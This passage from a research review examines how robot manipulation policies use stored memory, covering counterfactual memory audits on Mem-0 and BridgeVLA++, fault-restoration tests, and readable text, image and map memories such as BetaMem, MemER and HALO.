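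The two masking results depend on how the researchers decided which traces were relevant, which the paper doesn't explain. Relevance isn't obvious, because each trace follows a part of the image through the whole episode rather than matching a single event. If they selected the traces with the largest weights, removing the others would have had little effect almost by definition. Even then, the Swap result would show that the content of the selected traces affects the robot's choice.

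Guo and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the hidden fact at these decision points. For seasonings, a probe on the memory state was correct 98.5% of the time. The policy got the whole sequence right in only 15 of its 23 completed runs, so it probably had the necessary information more often than it acted on it, though the comparison is rough because the probe was scored at individual decision points. A probe on the current input alone reached 37.4%, far above the 3.7% expected by chance, so the scene still contained some information about earlier steps.

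### Changing where a memory is stored

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, edit the robot's record of its own movements and leave the images alone. Their policy stores visual information in a fixed number of memory slots, and the path of the robot's joints determines which slots it uses. It summarises this path with a signature, which includes terms such as

$$\int_{u_1 < u_2} dS^i_{u_1}\, dS^j_{u_2},$$

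where $S^i$ and $S^j$ are the positions of two joints. If joint $i$ moves by one unit and joint $j$ then does the same, this term is 1. If $j$ moves first, it is 0. The signature thus records the order of movements but is largely unaffected by their speed.

In histories from five physical tasks, changing the recorded speed, sampling rate or starting offset kept the similarity between the original and edited slot use at 86.5% to 92.4% of the maximum. Reversing the path reduced it to 37.8%. A second score, which combines the similarity of what the policy reads from memory with whether it chooses the same action, fell to 41.6% when the path was reversed but stayed above 92% with the other edits. The order of the robot's movements clearly affects what it retrieves, but none of the edits changed what the robot had seen, so they don't test whether a different visual cue would lead to a different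 choice.

The robot's past movements may also provide some of the information it needs. In several tasks the right choice depends on where an object came from, and an arm moves differently when it fetches something from the left or the right. A version given only the path signature, with no stored images, averaged 45.5% progress through the tasks, compared with 25.5% for a policy using only the current observation and 69.2% for the full system.

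*TFP* (2026) proposes that a policy should keep its estimate of task progress while the scene is stable or hidden, and revise it around contact, release and the start of a new subgoal. One way to test this is to edit the memory just before and just after the robot touches an object, and check whether only contact updates the estimate.

### Whether edited histories are too unusual

An edited history may show a block jumping from one cover to another between two frames, which never happens in a real recording. A network can behave strangely on inputs so unlike its training data. Even unedited histories have this problem to some extent. *MEMER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls policies that simply receive long histories "brittle under covariate shift", meaning that they tend to fail when the inputs differ from those in training. The noise and zeros inserted into *μVLA*'s memory showed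 how badly unfamiliar inputs can distort an ablation.

The matched controls address much of this objection. In *SimpleMemVLA*, the choice stayed the same when the event was replaced with donor frames from another run that showed the same cover. If splicing were the problem, those frames should also have changed the choice. The control for masking is weaker. A policy may tolerate a grey gap in frames it normally ignores but malfunction when the gap falls on a frame it relies on. Masking the evidence would then both remove information and cause a malfunction, and masking other frames as a control would measure neither effect. This is another reason to give more weight to replacements, especially when the policy switches to the specific target shown in the donor frames.

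Zhang and colleagues avoid splicing by comparing two complete, legitimate pasts, and they score each choice by the action that its past warrants.

Researchers can also remove information before training, so that the policy never encounters an unfamiliar history. *SimpleMemVLA* compares a policy that receives the full video with three variants that have the same backbone, data and action head but different access to the past. On 16 simulated memory tasks, the full video gave an average success rate of 88.3%. Eight evenly spaced frames without their order or times gave 31.5%, a summary of 64 tokens gave 22.6%, and a recurrent state of 16 tokens gave 20.6%. The summary was almost as good as the full video for counting swings (92% compared with 96%), but averaged only 13.5% on tasks that require keeping track of hidden objects.

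Unfamiliar inputs can't explain these gaps, although better versions of the three alternatives might narrow them. Because each variant is a separately trained policy, the comparison shows which information helps this design learn the tasks. To see what one trained policy relied on at a particular moment, researchers can edit its history at that single decision.

### Why general-purpose policies gave a different result

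Octo's stored history was almost entirely redundant, and the policy didn't switch to the matching action when Liao and Cao injected a different past. *SimpleMemVLA* and Chameleon did switch. These findings are compatible because the policies had learned from different tasks. Octo had rarely needed the past in training, whereas the two memory policies had learned tasks where the decisive event was out of view by the time the robot had to choose, and the researchers edited that event in the history.

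Most of the past may be redundant even for a policy that uses its memory well. Masking irrelevant frames did not change *SimpleMemVLA*'s choices, so averaging the effect of masking randomly chosen frames could make its history seem to hardly matter. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that mostly don't require memory, *SimpleMemVLA* averaged 97.5%, the same as the best policy it was compared with that lacked a long history.

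Training on memory tasks is not enough, though. The variants with a summary or a recurrent state learned from the same demonstrations as the full policy and still failed most of the time. Octo and *SimpleMemVLA* also differ in the length of the history, how it reaches the action head and the size of the network, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time while repeating the donor test.

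## Testing whether memory selects the warranted action

When a robot given donor frames goes to tray B, the frames have evidently influenced its choice, but this doesn't show how reliably the robot's own past leads it to the right tray. Zhang and colleagues designed the Counterfactual Memory Audit to measure that reliability in trained policies. The audit repeats the two-tray comparison over many pairs of pasts and scores each action against the one its past warrants.

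They regard the trace swaps in Chameleon as the closest earlier work, because Guo and colleagues also scored which step the robot chose. Those swaps replaced one trace in an existing memory. In the audit, the policy instead builds each memory from a complete past and must choose correctly after each of the two pasts.

### Two pasts that end in the same present

The simulator produces both histories from the task's ordinary movements, so neither contains cuts or inserted frames. The policy updates its memory as usual during each history, producing $M_A$ for tray A and $M_B$ for tray B. Both histories then reach the same situation.

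The researchers check that the two situations are identical. They compare the whole current input, including the encoded images, the controller's clocks and the actions left over from the previous chunk. They also compare the physical state of the simulated world, which the policy never receives. They discard any pair that fails a check. But they may not discard a pair because of what the robot did, or replace one after seeing an action, because they could then end up with mostly pairs in which memory happened to work.

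They then query the policy once with each memory, using the same current input $x$ and the same starting noise $\varepsilon$:

$$a_A = \pi(x, M_A, \varepsilon), \qquad a_B = \pi(x, M_B, \varepsilon).$$

They save both action chunks before scoring either, then score each one in two "worlds", which gives four scores. The worlds are physically identical and differ only in the scoring rule, which counts tray A as correct in world A and tray B as correct in world B. They leave the current images intact throughout.

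### Sensitivity, faithfulness, value and reliability

The first measure, sensitivity, is the average difference between the two actions. If a chunk has $K$ steps of $d$ numbers each, then

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert a_A - a_B \rVert}{\sqrt{Kd}}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and seeds. $S$ is zero only if memory never changes the action. It has no sign, so it doesn't show which tray the change favours.

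Measuring the choice requires a rule for deciding which tray an action favours. In the tray task, which Chen and colleagues call Put Back Block, the rule takes the block's progress towards each tray as a fraction of the distance between the trays. The action selects the tray with more progress, provided that the lead exceeds 0.05. The score $Y_A(a)$ is $+1$ if the action selects tray A, $-1$ if it selects tray B, and 0 if the lead is too small to tell. $Y_B(a)$ does the same with tray B as the correct one. Signed faithfulness scores each action in the world that matches its memory:

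$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(Y_A(a_A) + Y_B(a_B)\big)\right].$$

The score $F$ equals the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones. It is 1 for a policy that is always right and $-1$ for one that is always wrong. An $F$ of zero can come from guessing, from always picking the same tray, or from actions too short to show a choice, so the researchers also report the shares of correct and ambiguous choices.

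Suppose the robot heads for tray A with either memory, but takes a slightly less direct path with the memory of tray B. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Progress towards A | Progress towards B | Score in world A | Score in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_A$, with the memory of tray A | 0.30 | −0.20 | +1 | −1 |
| $a_B$, with the memory of tray B | 0.24 | −0.14 | +1 | −1 |

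The motions differ, so $S$ is above zero. But $a_A$ scores $+1$ in its own world and $a_B$ scores $-1$ in its own, which gives

$$F = \tfrac12\big(1 + (-1)\big) = 0.$$

The third measure, matched-world value, replaces the three-way score with the progress itself. If $V_A(a)$ is the progress that action $a$ makes towards tray A, and $V_B(a)$ the progress towards tray B, then

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(V_A(a_A) - V_A(a_B) + V_B(a_B) - V_B(a_A)\big)\right].$$

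The subtractions cancel whatever the two actions have in common. A policy that always drives straight to tray A makes the same progress with either memory, so its $U$ is zero. In the example,

$$U = \tfrac12\big(0.30 - 0.24 + (-0.14) - (-0.20)\big) = 0.06.$$

The memory of tray B pulled the arm towards B, but too weakly to change the choice. $U$ detects this pull, but $F$ doesn't. A companion measure, absolute regret, is 1 minus the average progress that each action makes in its own world, with progress converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The reference value of 1 is not the best that the robot could achieve in one chunk, so regret doesn't show how much of the shortfall was avoidable.

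The strictest measure, reliability, counts the pairs that are fully reliable, meaning the policy selects the warranted tray with both memories under every seed. With three seeds, all six choices must be correct.

The six choices within a pair share the same two histories and scene, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore estimate uncertainty by redrawing whole pairs at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the averages vary.

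### Right on average, wrong at one tray

The tests mainly examined Mem-0, a policy by Chen and colleagues. In these tasks, Mem-0 treats the whole episode as a single subtask, so its anchor is the encoding of the first image. Because the anchor has only one slot, its attention weight is always 1, and the network adds a transformed copy of that encoding to the encoding of the current image. Mem-0 therefore can't retrieve the wrong anchor. If the anchor comes from the right image and the robot still picks the wrong tray, the error comes from how Mem-0 encoded the image or how it used the encoding afterwards.

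Zhang and colleagues first checked whether Mem-0 could do the tasks at all. It completed 20 of 20 ordinary Put Back runs and 19 of 20 runs of a second task, Swap. The table gives the audit's results, with 95% intervals where the researchers calculated them.

| Measure | Put Back | Later decision in Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity $S$ | 0.054 (0.051 to 0.057) | 0.059 (0.053 to 0.065) |
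| Correct choices | 72.9% (67.7% to 78.1%) | 50% |
| Signed faithfulness $F$ | 0.529 (0.422 to 0.633) | 0 |
| Matched-world value $U$ | 0.185 (0.155 to 0.215) | −0.019 (−0.031 to −0.008) |
| Absolute regret | 0.442 | 0.772 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

Memory clearly helped in Put Back, where the policy made 280 correct choices, 77 wrong ones and 27 ambiguous ones out of 384. But fewer than a third of the pairs were fully reliable, even though the policy had just completed the task 20 times in a row.

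Mem-0's errors were concentrated in some of the pairs. If each choice had an independent 72.9% chance of being right, its overall average, Mem-0 would get all six right in about 15% of pairs. That would make about 10 reliable pairs instead of 20. Most of the difference between pairs came from one tray. When the block belonged on target 3, Mem-0 chose correctly 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% for the other three targets.

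The same pattern appeared in pairs held back for checking. But the researchers never moved the trays, so they can't say whether the errors come from target 3's position or something else about that target. The Put Back results changed little when they scored the first 5 commands of the chunk, all 30 or three lengths in between, and when they varied the required lead from 0.025 to 0.075.

### Every action changes, but no choice does

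In Swap, the robot swaps the positions of two identical-looking blocks and then presses a button. There are three trays, one of them empty at first, so the robot has to put one block on the empty tray, move the other block to the first one's tray, and then move the first block to the tray the other left. Partway through, it holds a block and could put it on either of two empty trays. Only its memory of the earlier moves shows which one is right. The researchers audited this moment, after the robot had lifted the block but before it moved towards a tray.

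The two memories in every pair produced different movements, but both movements went to the same tray. The robot was therefore right with one memory and wrong with the other, as in the worked example. Sensitivity was 0.059, slightly higher than in Put Back, so the two tasks would have looked about equal if judged only by how much memory changed the action. $U$ was slightly negative, which means that on average the memory that matched the world led to slightly less progress than the other one.

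The result also depends on when one reads the action. At earlier points in Swap, and in a third task called Rearrange, memory changed the action, but every choice was ambiguous because the arm was still moving to grasp a block it would need in either case. The zeros in these cases reflect that ambiguity, unlike the zero at the later Swap decision, where the arm had clearly chosen a tray.

Mem-0 completed 19 of 20 Swap runs even though its memory never determined which tray it chose in the audit. Later replanning might correct some wrong choices, but more likely the constructed histories lead to situations that the policy seldom reaches by itself. The researchers tried to reproduce the 24 pairs exactly from ordinary runs and could not. The audit therefore shows what Mem-0 does in situations that may be rare in normal operation.

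### Exchanging the memory during ordinary runs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether memory also guides the robot in situations nobody has arranged by interrupting ordinary Put Back runs. They chose when to interrupt using a rule fixed in advance that did not depend on the run's outcome. They replaced only the robot's stored history and then let the robot continue, with each action now affecting what it saw next.

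They tested Mem-0 and a second policy separately. *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that predicts the gripper's next important pose and leaves the path to a motion planner. A coarse step first finds the right region of the scene. It can use encoded views from the start, views from the two most recent poses, and some views that a small network has marked as completed subgoals. A fine step then sets the exact position, and can use a 3D copy of the initial scene in case the arm now blocks the camera. In Put Back, both the initial views and the 3D copy would show the block on its original tray.

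| History given to the robot | Mem-0: successes | BridgeVLA++: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, rebuilt | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| One from an episode with a different tray | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the other episode's history, both robots failed in all 48 continuations of each policy, each time by committing to the tray in the inserted history. Rebuilding the robot's own history in the same way did almost no harm. Mem-0's single failure in that condition was physical and happened after the robot had gone to the right tray.

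A further experiment with Mem-0 compared an inserted history with an empty memory. With the inserted history, the robot's first sustained movement was towards the donor's tray more often, by 58 percentage points at an early moment and 67 at a later one. With the memory cleared, the robot succeeded in 5 of 24 runs at the early moment and 6 of 24 at the later one, about the rate expected from guessing among four trays. As in the earlier donor tests, a malfunction alone would not explain why the robot went to one particular wrong tray.

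These runs also show that an early reading can mislead. At the early moment, every reading of the action was ambiguous, although all 24 continuations with each history later committed to the tray in that history. At the later moment, as the robot grasped the block in the middle of the table, 21 of 24 readings already matched. BridgeVLA++ is the clearest example, because its action depended on its history in the constructed audit, but all 96 scores were ambiguous. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that its memory didn't guide it, but the ordinary runs showed that its memory decided the outcome.

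Mem-0 has a perfect record here but scored 72.9% in the constructed pairs. Ambiguity can't explain the difference, since 77 of the constructed choices were plainly wrong. The results may differ because the two tests count different things. A robot that starts towards the wrong tray and then corrects itself is wrong in the constructed audit, but still commits to the right tray in a full run. The constructed situations may also be harder. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations, for example by letting the robot continue after each wrong choice in the constructed pairs.

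### Restoring 4,096 bytes

The exchange replaced the whole memory at once, so it could not show which part mattered. A fault experiment on Swap came closer to showing this. Researchers erased Mem-0's memory during a run, let the robot continue, and later restored some or all of it.

In a first set of 24 episodes, erasing the memory lowered success at each of the three stages tested. Rebuilding the memory from the full observed history at the robot's next query recovered all 12 successes lost to the fault in the main comparison.

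The second set had 36 new episodes and a longer fault, which lasted 30 or 90 commands. It compared three treatments after the fault.

| Treatment | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| No fault (for reference) | 26 of 36 |
| Fault, nothing restored | 6 of 36 |
| Fault, then original anchor restored | 20 of 36 |
| Fault, then whole memory rebuilt | 20 of 36 |

Restoring the anchor alone raised success by 38.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 27.8 to 50.0. Fifteen episodes improved and one got worse. The anchor takes up 4,096 bytes. A full backup of the memory takes up 126,976 bytes, 31 times as much, because it holds the anchor and 30 recent observations, each the same size as the anchor.

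The last two rows have equal scores because restoring the anchor and rebuilding everything produced identical memories, and from then on identical actions. Mem-0 keeps recording after a fault, so it had already refilled its 30 recent observations by the time of the repair. The only lasting damage was to the anchor, which held an image from after the fault instead of the first image of the episode. The equal scores don't show that recent observations are unimportant, since Chen and colleagues found that Mem-0 does worse at Swap without them (39% compared with 67%).

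The comparison with the unrepaired robots is more informative for the same reason. At the moment of repair, both groups had the same recent observations and a full anchor slot, and differed only in which image the slot contained. Chen and colleagues had already shown that Mem-0 needs an anchor, since removing it reduced Swap success from 67% to 15%. The fault experiment shows that the slot's content also matters, and that a robot can still use the right content after acting without it for a while. The repaired robots still succeeded in six fewer episodes than robots without a fault, perhaps because some had already moved a block to a place from which they couldn't recover.

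This result seems at odds with the constructed Swap pairs, in which memory never changed the tray. A swap involves several decisions, and the anchor may matter for one of the others. The researchers recorded only whether the whole task succeeded, so we can't tell which decision the restored image corrected.

### Does irrelevant history change the choice?

Two pasts with different trays also differ in other ways, such as the path the arm took. To test whether such details affected the choice, Zhang and colleagues made two versions of each past. In both, the block came from the same tray, but the arm's detours were mirror images of each other. The number of memory updates and the final situation were the same. This made four histories for each of 48 pairs in Put Back.

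Mem-0 chose correctly 75.3% of the time with one detour and 75.7% with the other. A small difference doesn't prove much by itself, since a test with too little data can miss a real effect. The researchers therefore set limits on the difference in advance, 10 percentage points for the choice and 0.05 for the value, and required the whole 90% interval to fall inside them. It did for both measures and for a check on whether the detour changed the effect of the tray. The researchers limit their claim to these two detours. A past with an extra object on the table or a failed grasp could still affect the choice.

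To check the audit, the researchers also ran it on policies whose results they could roughly predict. In a task that requires the robot to update its memory, two simple policies made individual errors at rates of 21.7% and 10.0% while their average scores stayed positive, so the audit could detect errors that an average hides. A recurrent policy that had learned to follow routes in order scored $F = 1$. On 48 pairs of Put Back, a controller built with information about which tray was correct also scored $F = 1$.

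The last check used the same action for both memories, which gave $F = U = 0$. The formulas guarantee this result, and the researchers describe the check as a test of consistency only. A harder test would have used a policy whose memory strongly affects its movements but has nothing to do with the trays. That could show how often the audit wrongly credits memory.

### Reactions to a change that carries no new fact

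In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much a robot's behaviour changes when its stored records change but the fact they record doesn't. They used two versions of RememberColor, one with three colours and one with five. The robot attempted each task twice, and the researchers altered its records just before the second attempt. They counted how often a success turned into a failure or the reverse over 388 pairs of attempts.

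| Change to the stored records | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Replaced with an exact copy | 0% |
| Numbers altered by the smallest amount the computer can represent | 11.9% |
| Replaced with other records of the same colour | 13.1% |
| Replaced with records of a different colour | 14.2% |

The outcome differed in about one run in eight after a numerical change far too small to alter any remembered fact. Some of these differences may come from the procedure for inserting altered records, which the exact copies did not go through. Changing the colour added only about 1 percentage point to the effect of changing the record (90% interval −2.3 to 4.4).

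This doesn't show that such policies generally ignore stored facts. The robot saw the colour again on the second attempt, so it didn't need to remember it. Its success rates, 34.0% with three colours and 23.5% with five, were also close to guessing. But the experiment does show that the change of action in all 64 audit pairs means little. Two different pasts always leave different numbers in memory, and a network can react to those numbers without extracting any information from them.

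A reader with a simple fixed rule gave the opposite result. Luo and colleagues had it look up which drawer held an object in 401 cases. Records with a different drawer changed all 401 decisions, while other records of the same drawer and tiny numerical changes changed none. This is purely fact-specific use, but it is little evidence about a neural network that has to learn the lookup.

Their results also support scoring pairs one by one. In the three-colour task, records of a different colour changed 31 of 193 outcomes, 19 for the worse and 12 for the better. The success rate fell by only 3.6 points because most of the changes cancelled out. In a simulated shell game, where touching the right cup at any time counts as success, the robot went to the right cup first in only 88 of 177 successful episodes. When it had no access to its memory, it did so in 88 of 178.

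### How far the audit reaches

The constructed pairs show what a policy does at an ambiguous decision but not how often such decisions arise, so Zhang and colleagues searched 96 undisturbed episodes for decisions of the same type and found them in 86. The robot's choice agreed with its past in 52 of these and went against it in 12, and the other 22 cases were unclear. So the problem occurs without anyone arranging it, although Mem-0 chose correctly in most of the clear cases. The success rate was 55 percentage points lower in episodes with poorer decisions, but this is a correlation, and a difficult layout could cause both the poor decision and the failure. The researchers had chosen in advance to use the number of steps still needed as their main comparison, but the result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

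The evidence comes from two policies and three tasks, all with a choice between a few trays. Both policies store encoded images; recurrent memories appeared only in the calibration, on simple tasks. Each kind of decision needs a hand-written rule for identifying which branch an action selects. This is straightforward for trays but much harder for tasks such as folding a shirt or wiping a table until it is clean. Checking that the present is identical is also harder outside a simulator, because the world is difficult to put back exactly as it was. The researchers also ran a version on a physical two-armed robot, and its actions again changed with memory more readily than it chose the right target.

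They also tested whether the audit's scores improve predictions beyond strong simple baselines. In two comparisons on held-out data, the scores did not. Constructing pairs of histories is probably not worth the effort for someone who only wants to forecast which runs will fail. However, a forecast of failure wouldn't show that Mem-0 usually chose the warranted tray for three of the targets in the constructed Put Back pairs but seldom for the fourth.

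## What memories written as text, images and maps can explain

If a robot keeps notes, photographs or a map, a person can look up where the block came from without decoding numbers like those in Mem-0's anchor. How much these records explain about the robot's choice of tray depends largely on how they reach the part of the policy that moves the arm.

### From an observation to a record to an action

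Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BetaMem*, describe each step of an external memory. A vision-language model goes through the robot's observations in short windows and proposes records. The system checks each proposal against its source and stores those that pass. A record about an object has the form

$$(e, f, v, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{T}, c, E, r, \sigma), \qquad \mathcal{T} = (I_{\text{valid}}, t_{\text{obs}}, t_{\text{commit}}).$$

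Here $e$ is the object, $f$ a property or relation, $v$ its value and $\mathcal{S}$ the place. $\mathcal{T}$ contains the period the record describes, the time of the observation and the time the system stored this version. The remaining entries are a confidence value $c$, pointers $E$ to the original images or sound, a revision number $r$ and a status $\sigma$, such as "observed", "inferred" or "stale".

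In the tray task, a record could state that the block was on tray A for the first 12 seconds and point to a frame from second 3. When the robot moves the block, BetaMem updates the block's location but keeps the earlier location, which this task requires, in a log of events.

Shared identifiers for objects, places and events link the records, so the system can find the same fact in several ways. BetaMem sorts its contents into six layers. The lowest holds the current scene and task, and the next three hold places, then objects and people, then past events. The top two hold regularities, such as where a key usually is, and procedures for recurring tasks.

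To retrieve a memory, the robot sends a question or a description of an object, and can limit the search by time and place. The system looks for matching words and for records whose numerical encoding is similar to the query's. It returns an answer or a ranked list of records, with their sources. A separate request fetches the original image. In simulated household tasks, the planner received a written answer and up to six old images alongside the current view, then generated its next actions.

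| Step | What to log | What a person can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The record and its source image | Whether the record matches the image | Whether the robot will ever need it |
| Index | The object, place and times | Whether the record belongs to the right block and moment | Whether a search will find it |
| Retrieve | The query and the records returned | Whether the relevant record reached the planner | Whether the planner used it |
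| Use | The planner's full input and output | Whether the chosen step fits the record | Whether the record was the reason |

BetaMem's results on EmbodiedMemory-Bench show why the last two steps need logging. The planning model's average success rate was 38.4% with BetaMem and 25.4% without it. On tasks that required keeping track of changes in the scene, success rose from 26.6% to 60.7% with BetaMem. But on tasks that involved earlier failed interactions, it fell from 11.8% to 9.1%, even though BetaMem has a dedicated function for recording the outcomes of actions. The averages don't show whether BetaMem didn't record the failures, the search missed them, or the planner received them but didn't use them.

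### Notes that the robot rewrites

Torne and colleagues train MEM's high-level policy to keep notes by having it learn from example summaries. To make these, they list the subtasks in a recorded episode and whether each succeeded, then prompt a language model to summarise what still matters for the rest of the task. The contents of the robot's notes therefore depend on what the language model selected as relevant.

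Torne and colleagues tested the system on tasks that require up to 15 minutes of memory, such as cleaning a kitchen or fetching everything needed for a recipe in an unfamiliar kitchen. Performance fell when they removed either the notes or the recent video. The robot needs the notes to keep track of the recipe and remember which doors it has opened. Without the video, it could get stuck washing a plate because it couldn't tell how long it had been washing.

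They also tried a more complete log that listed all the past subtasks in order. The policy performed significantly worse with it, although such a log would seem better for explaining what the robot did. In the demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appears once. A robot that keeps missing the bowl adds the same line with each attempt, which produces a history unlike those in training. The learned notes stay the same until the robot has the bowl, which helps the robot, but someone who reads them afterwards won't learn about the failed attempts.

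Those failures can still affect the next action because they remain in the recent video. In one test, the robot had to open a fridge without knowing which side the door opened from. After training on examples of failed attempts and corrections, the policy with memory was much better at switching sides than the one without. A person reading only the notes would not see why the robot switched.

Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a design without this second route. A high-level model receives the previous notes $m_{t-1}$, the observation $o_t$ and the overall instruction $l$. It writes new notes $m_t$ and a subtask $s_t$. The low-level policy then produces the action chunk $a$ from the current observation and the subtask alone:

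$$\pi(a, s_t, m_t \mid o_t, m_{t-1}, l) = \pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid o_t, s_t)\;\pi_{\text{high}}(s_t, m_t \mid o_t, m_{t-1}, l).$$

The past can affect the arm only through the words of the subtask, which anyone can read, and through any traces it left in the current observation.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it on a table. The results table gives the percentage of runs that completed each stage.

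| Stage | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the radio | 100% | 100% |
| Pick it up | 10% | 30% |
| Press the button | 0% | 10% |
| Put it on the table | 10% | 20% |

After picking up the radio, the policy without notes skipped the button and generated the subtask of placing the radio on the table. With notes, it recorded that it had the radio and that pressing the button came next. It still seldom managed to press the button, but the correct subtask in the log suggests that the problem was the movement rather than the plan.

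The evidence for better performance is weak. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and on a physical robot the average success rate over four stages rose only from 62.5% to 66.3%, or one more success in 20 trials at each of the last three stages. The robot's log was still informative because its notes can include failures. After a missed grasp, the policy could record that the object was not secured, then command the arm to reopen the gripper and try again.

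Readers of this log should look for the source of a subtask in the previous notes. In the training objective that Xu and colleagues give, the model predicts the new notes and the subtask separately, each from the previous notes. The objective doesn't require the two to agree, so the new notes may give a sensible reason for a subtask that had a different cause.

### Choosing which images to keep

In MemER, Sridhar and colleagues store camera images instead of sentences. About once a second, a vision-language model receives the latest frames and, in practice, at most eight saved ones. It writes the next subtask and nominates recent frames to save. The system groups nominations that are up to five frames apart and saves the median frame of each group. If the model nominates frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the groups are {1, 3, 3, 4} and {10}, so the system saves frames 3 and 10.

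The low-level policy receives only the current images, the robot's joint positions and the subtask, so information about the past again reaches it only as readable text. Suppose the robot has looked into three opaque bins and then has to fetch ketchup. A person can check whether it saved a view of the right bin and whether the subtask sends it there. But if the saved image shows several objects, the person can't tell from it which of them the model recognised.

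The saved frames also reflect choices people made before training. For each kind of subtask, an annotator decided whether the first frame, the last frame or neither was worth saving. For example, the robot learns to save the last frame of looking into the centre bin but nothing from resetting its scoop. A frame may therefore be missing because the annotator's rule excluded it.

An explanation also needs exact times for subtasks and movements. The arm receives about two action chunks a second and keeps following the latest subtask while the slower model works on the next one. Without those times, someone could match a movement to a subtask that arrived too late to affect it.

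Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, keep up to eight minutes of observations and actions and let the policy select from them at each step. Their policy, HALO, forms a query $q_t$ from the current observation and the instruction. It compares the query with a key $k_i$ for each stored entry, $s_i = \langle q_t, k_i \rangle$, and keeps only the $k$ entries with the highest scores, $\mathcal{I}_k$. It then combines their contents $v_i$:

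$$c_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_k} e^{s_j}}\, v_i.$$

Ordinary attention gives every frame at least a little weight, so no frame can be ruled out. In HALO, entries outside the top $k$ have a weight of exactly zero and can't have contributed to that retrieval. With $k = 8$, the best setting in the tests, a person would examine eight entries rather than the full eight-minute recording. There would be more entries to examine if the network made a separate selection at each of several layers. As with any attention weight, a frame's selection doesn't show that it affected the action.

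To steer the selection towards useful moments, the researchers trained the same network to answer questions about the past, such as where an object had been. Language models wrote the questions and answers from descriptions of the recordings. When the policy learned to answer questions and imitate demonstrations at the same time, it succeeded in 64% of runs of an object-retrieval task. When it learned to answer questions first and to act afterwards, it succeeded in 44%, only slightly more than the 42% it achieved without training on questions.

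HALO was also compared with a policy whose memory consists of text summaries written by a vision-language model. The table shows success rates over 50 simulated runs per task.

| What the robot must remember | Ordinary attention | Text summaries | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where an object was | 26% | 36% | 64% |
| Which container a bowl came from | 23% | 13% | 32% |
| How many objects it has stored | 12% | 21% | 26% |
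| When it started heating a stove | 27% | 0% | 40% |

On physical robots, HALO averaged 55% over five tasks, compared with 36% for ordinary attention, but Shah and colleagues didn't test text summaries there. In simulation, the readable summaries clearly performed worse. This may reflect flaws in these summaries more than limits of text in general, since written records can include exact times, as BetaMem's do.

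### A memory that the action head can read and people can't

In *ActMem*, the model writes a short, readable subtask such as "pour the wine into the mug", but the action head receives the hidden states behind those words, along with features of the current view. SimpleMemVLA uses hidden states in a similar way, and its robot still chose correctly when the researchers deleted the word that named the target.

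*ActMem* compares separately trained versions of the policy on 26 simulated tasks, with ten trials each. The policy succeeded in 17.7% of trials without any history, 40.4% when the action head received only the words of a subtask generated from the full history, and 52.3% with the hidden states. The words alone thus provided about two-thirds of the improvement. Giving the action head all the history tokens directly led to 38.8% success, no better than the words alone.

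The wine task shows that the words can leave out information that the action head receives. The robot has to pour twice, and the scene looks almost the same after each pour. The researchers took 100 demonstrations and compared the average internal representation after the first pour with the average after the second. For features of the current view, the cosine similarity was 0.99, where 1 means that the two averages point in the same direction. For the hidden states, which the action head receives, it was 0.22. It was still only 0.25 when the researchers forced the model to use the same sentence both times, so that someone reading the sentence would see no difference.

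The count is therefore available to the action head, but it may not determine whether the robot pours again. Swapping the hidden states from the two moments would test whether it does. It is also unclear how much a fuller text could convey. The training data for these tasks contained only 69 different subtask phrases, and a sentence that included "for the second time" would have made the count readable.

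*ECoMEM* proposes combining readable records with a learned reader. The records describe states, events, progress and timing, and link to their evidence. The reader turns them into tokens and passes these directly to the vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls movement. A person can check every record but can't see what the reader extracted from it.

### Robots that describe their own past

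A robot can also tell people what it remembers. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (2022) explains how robots running the ArmarX software framework answer questions such as "Where have you seen the red cup?" The robot stores the recognised speech in its memory, and a separate skill treats it as a question. A neural network then uses attention to search compressed records of past events and generates a reply with the help of facts stored as plain text. The robot also stores the reply in its speech memory, so there is a record of what it told the user.

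*Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann et al., 2024) extends this idea to a robot's long-term experience. In a hierarchical memory, a general statement such as "I cleaned the kitchen" can sit above the individual events it summarises. If the levels remain linked, a listener who doubts the statement can ask for the details. *Learning to Forget* (2026) also uses a hierarchical memory for robots in long-term use. Forgetting complicates such accounts because a listener can't tell whether an event never happened or the robot no longer has a record of it. To address this, BetaMem is designed to keep a minimal record of permanent deletions where the rules permit one.

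Liu and colleagues measured how accurately BetaMem answers questions about the past. On M3-Bench-robot, a set of 100 videos with 1,277 questions, it answered only 48.1% correctly. Removing the links from its summaries to the original spoken words reduced this to 38.6%, so access to the source evidently helps. BetaMem was much better at recognising when it lacked an answer, with 89.9% accuracy on 446 unanswerable questions, although these were about written conversations.

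These scores measure whether an answer matches what happened, not whether it explains an action. Suppose someone asks the robot why it put the block on tray A, and it replies that the block came from there. If the robot's policy is to always put the block on A, this explanation is wrong, even though the recording shows that the block came from A.

This mistake is easy to make when one network chooses the action and another answers the question. HALO uses the same network to retrieve information for both, but the questions differ from the instructions that guide the movement, so the network may retrieve different moments for each.

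### Does readable memory explain the action?

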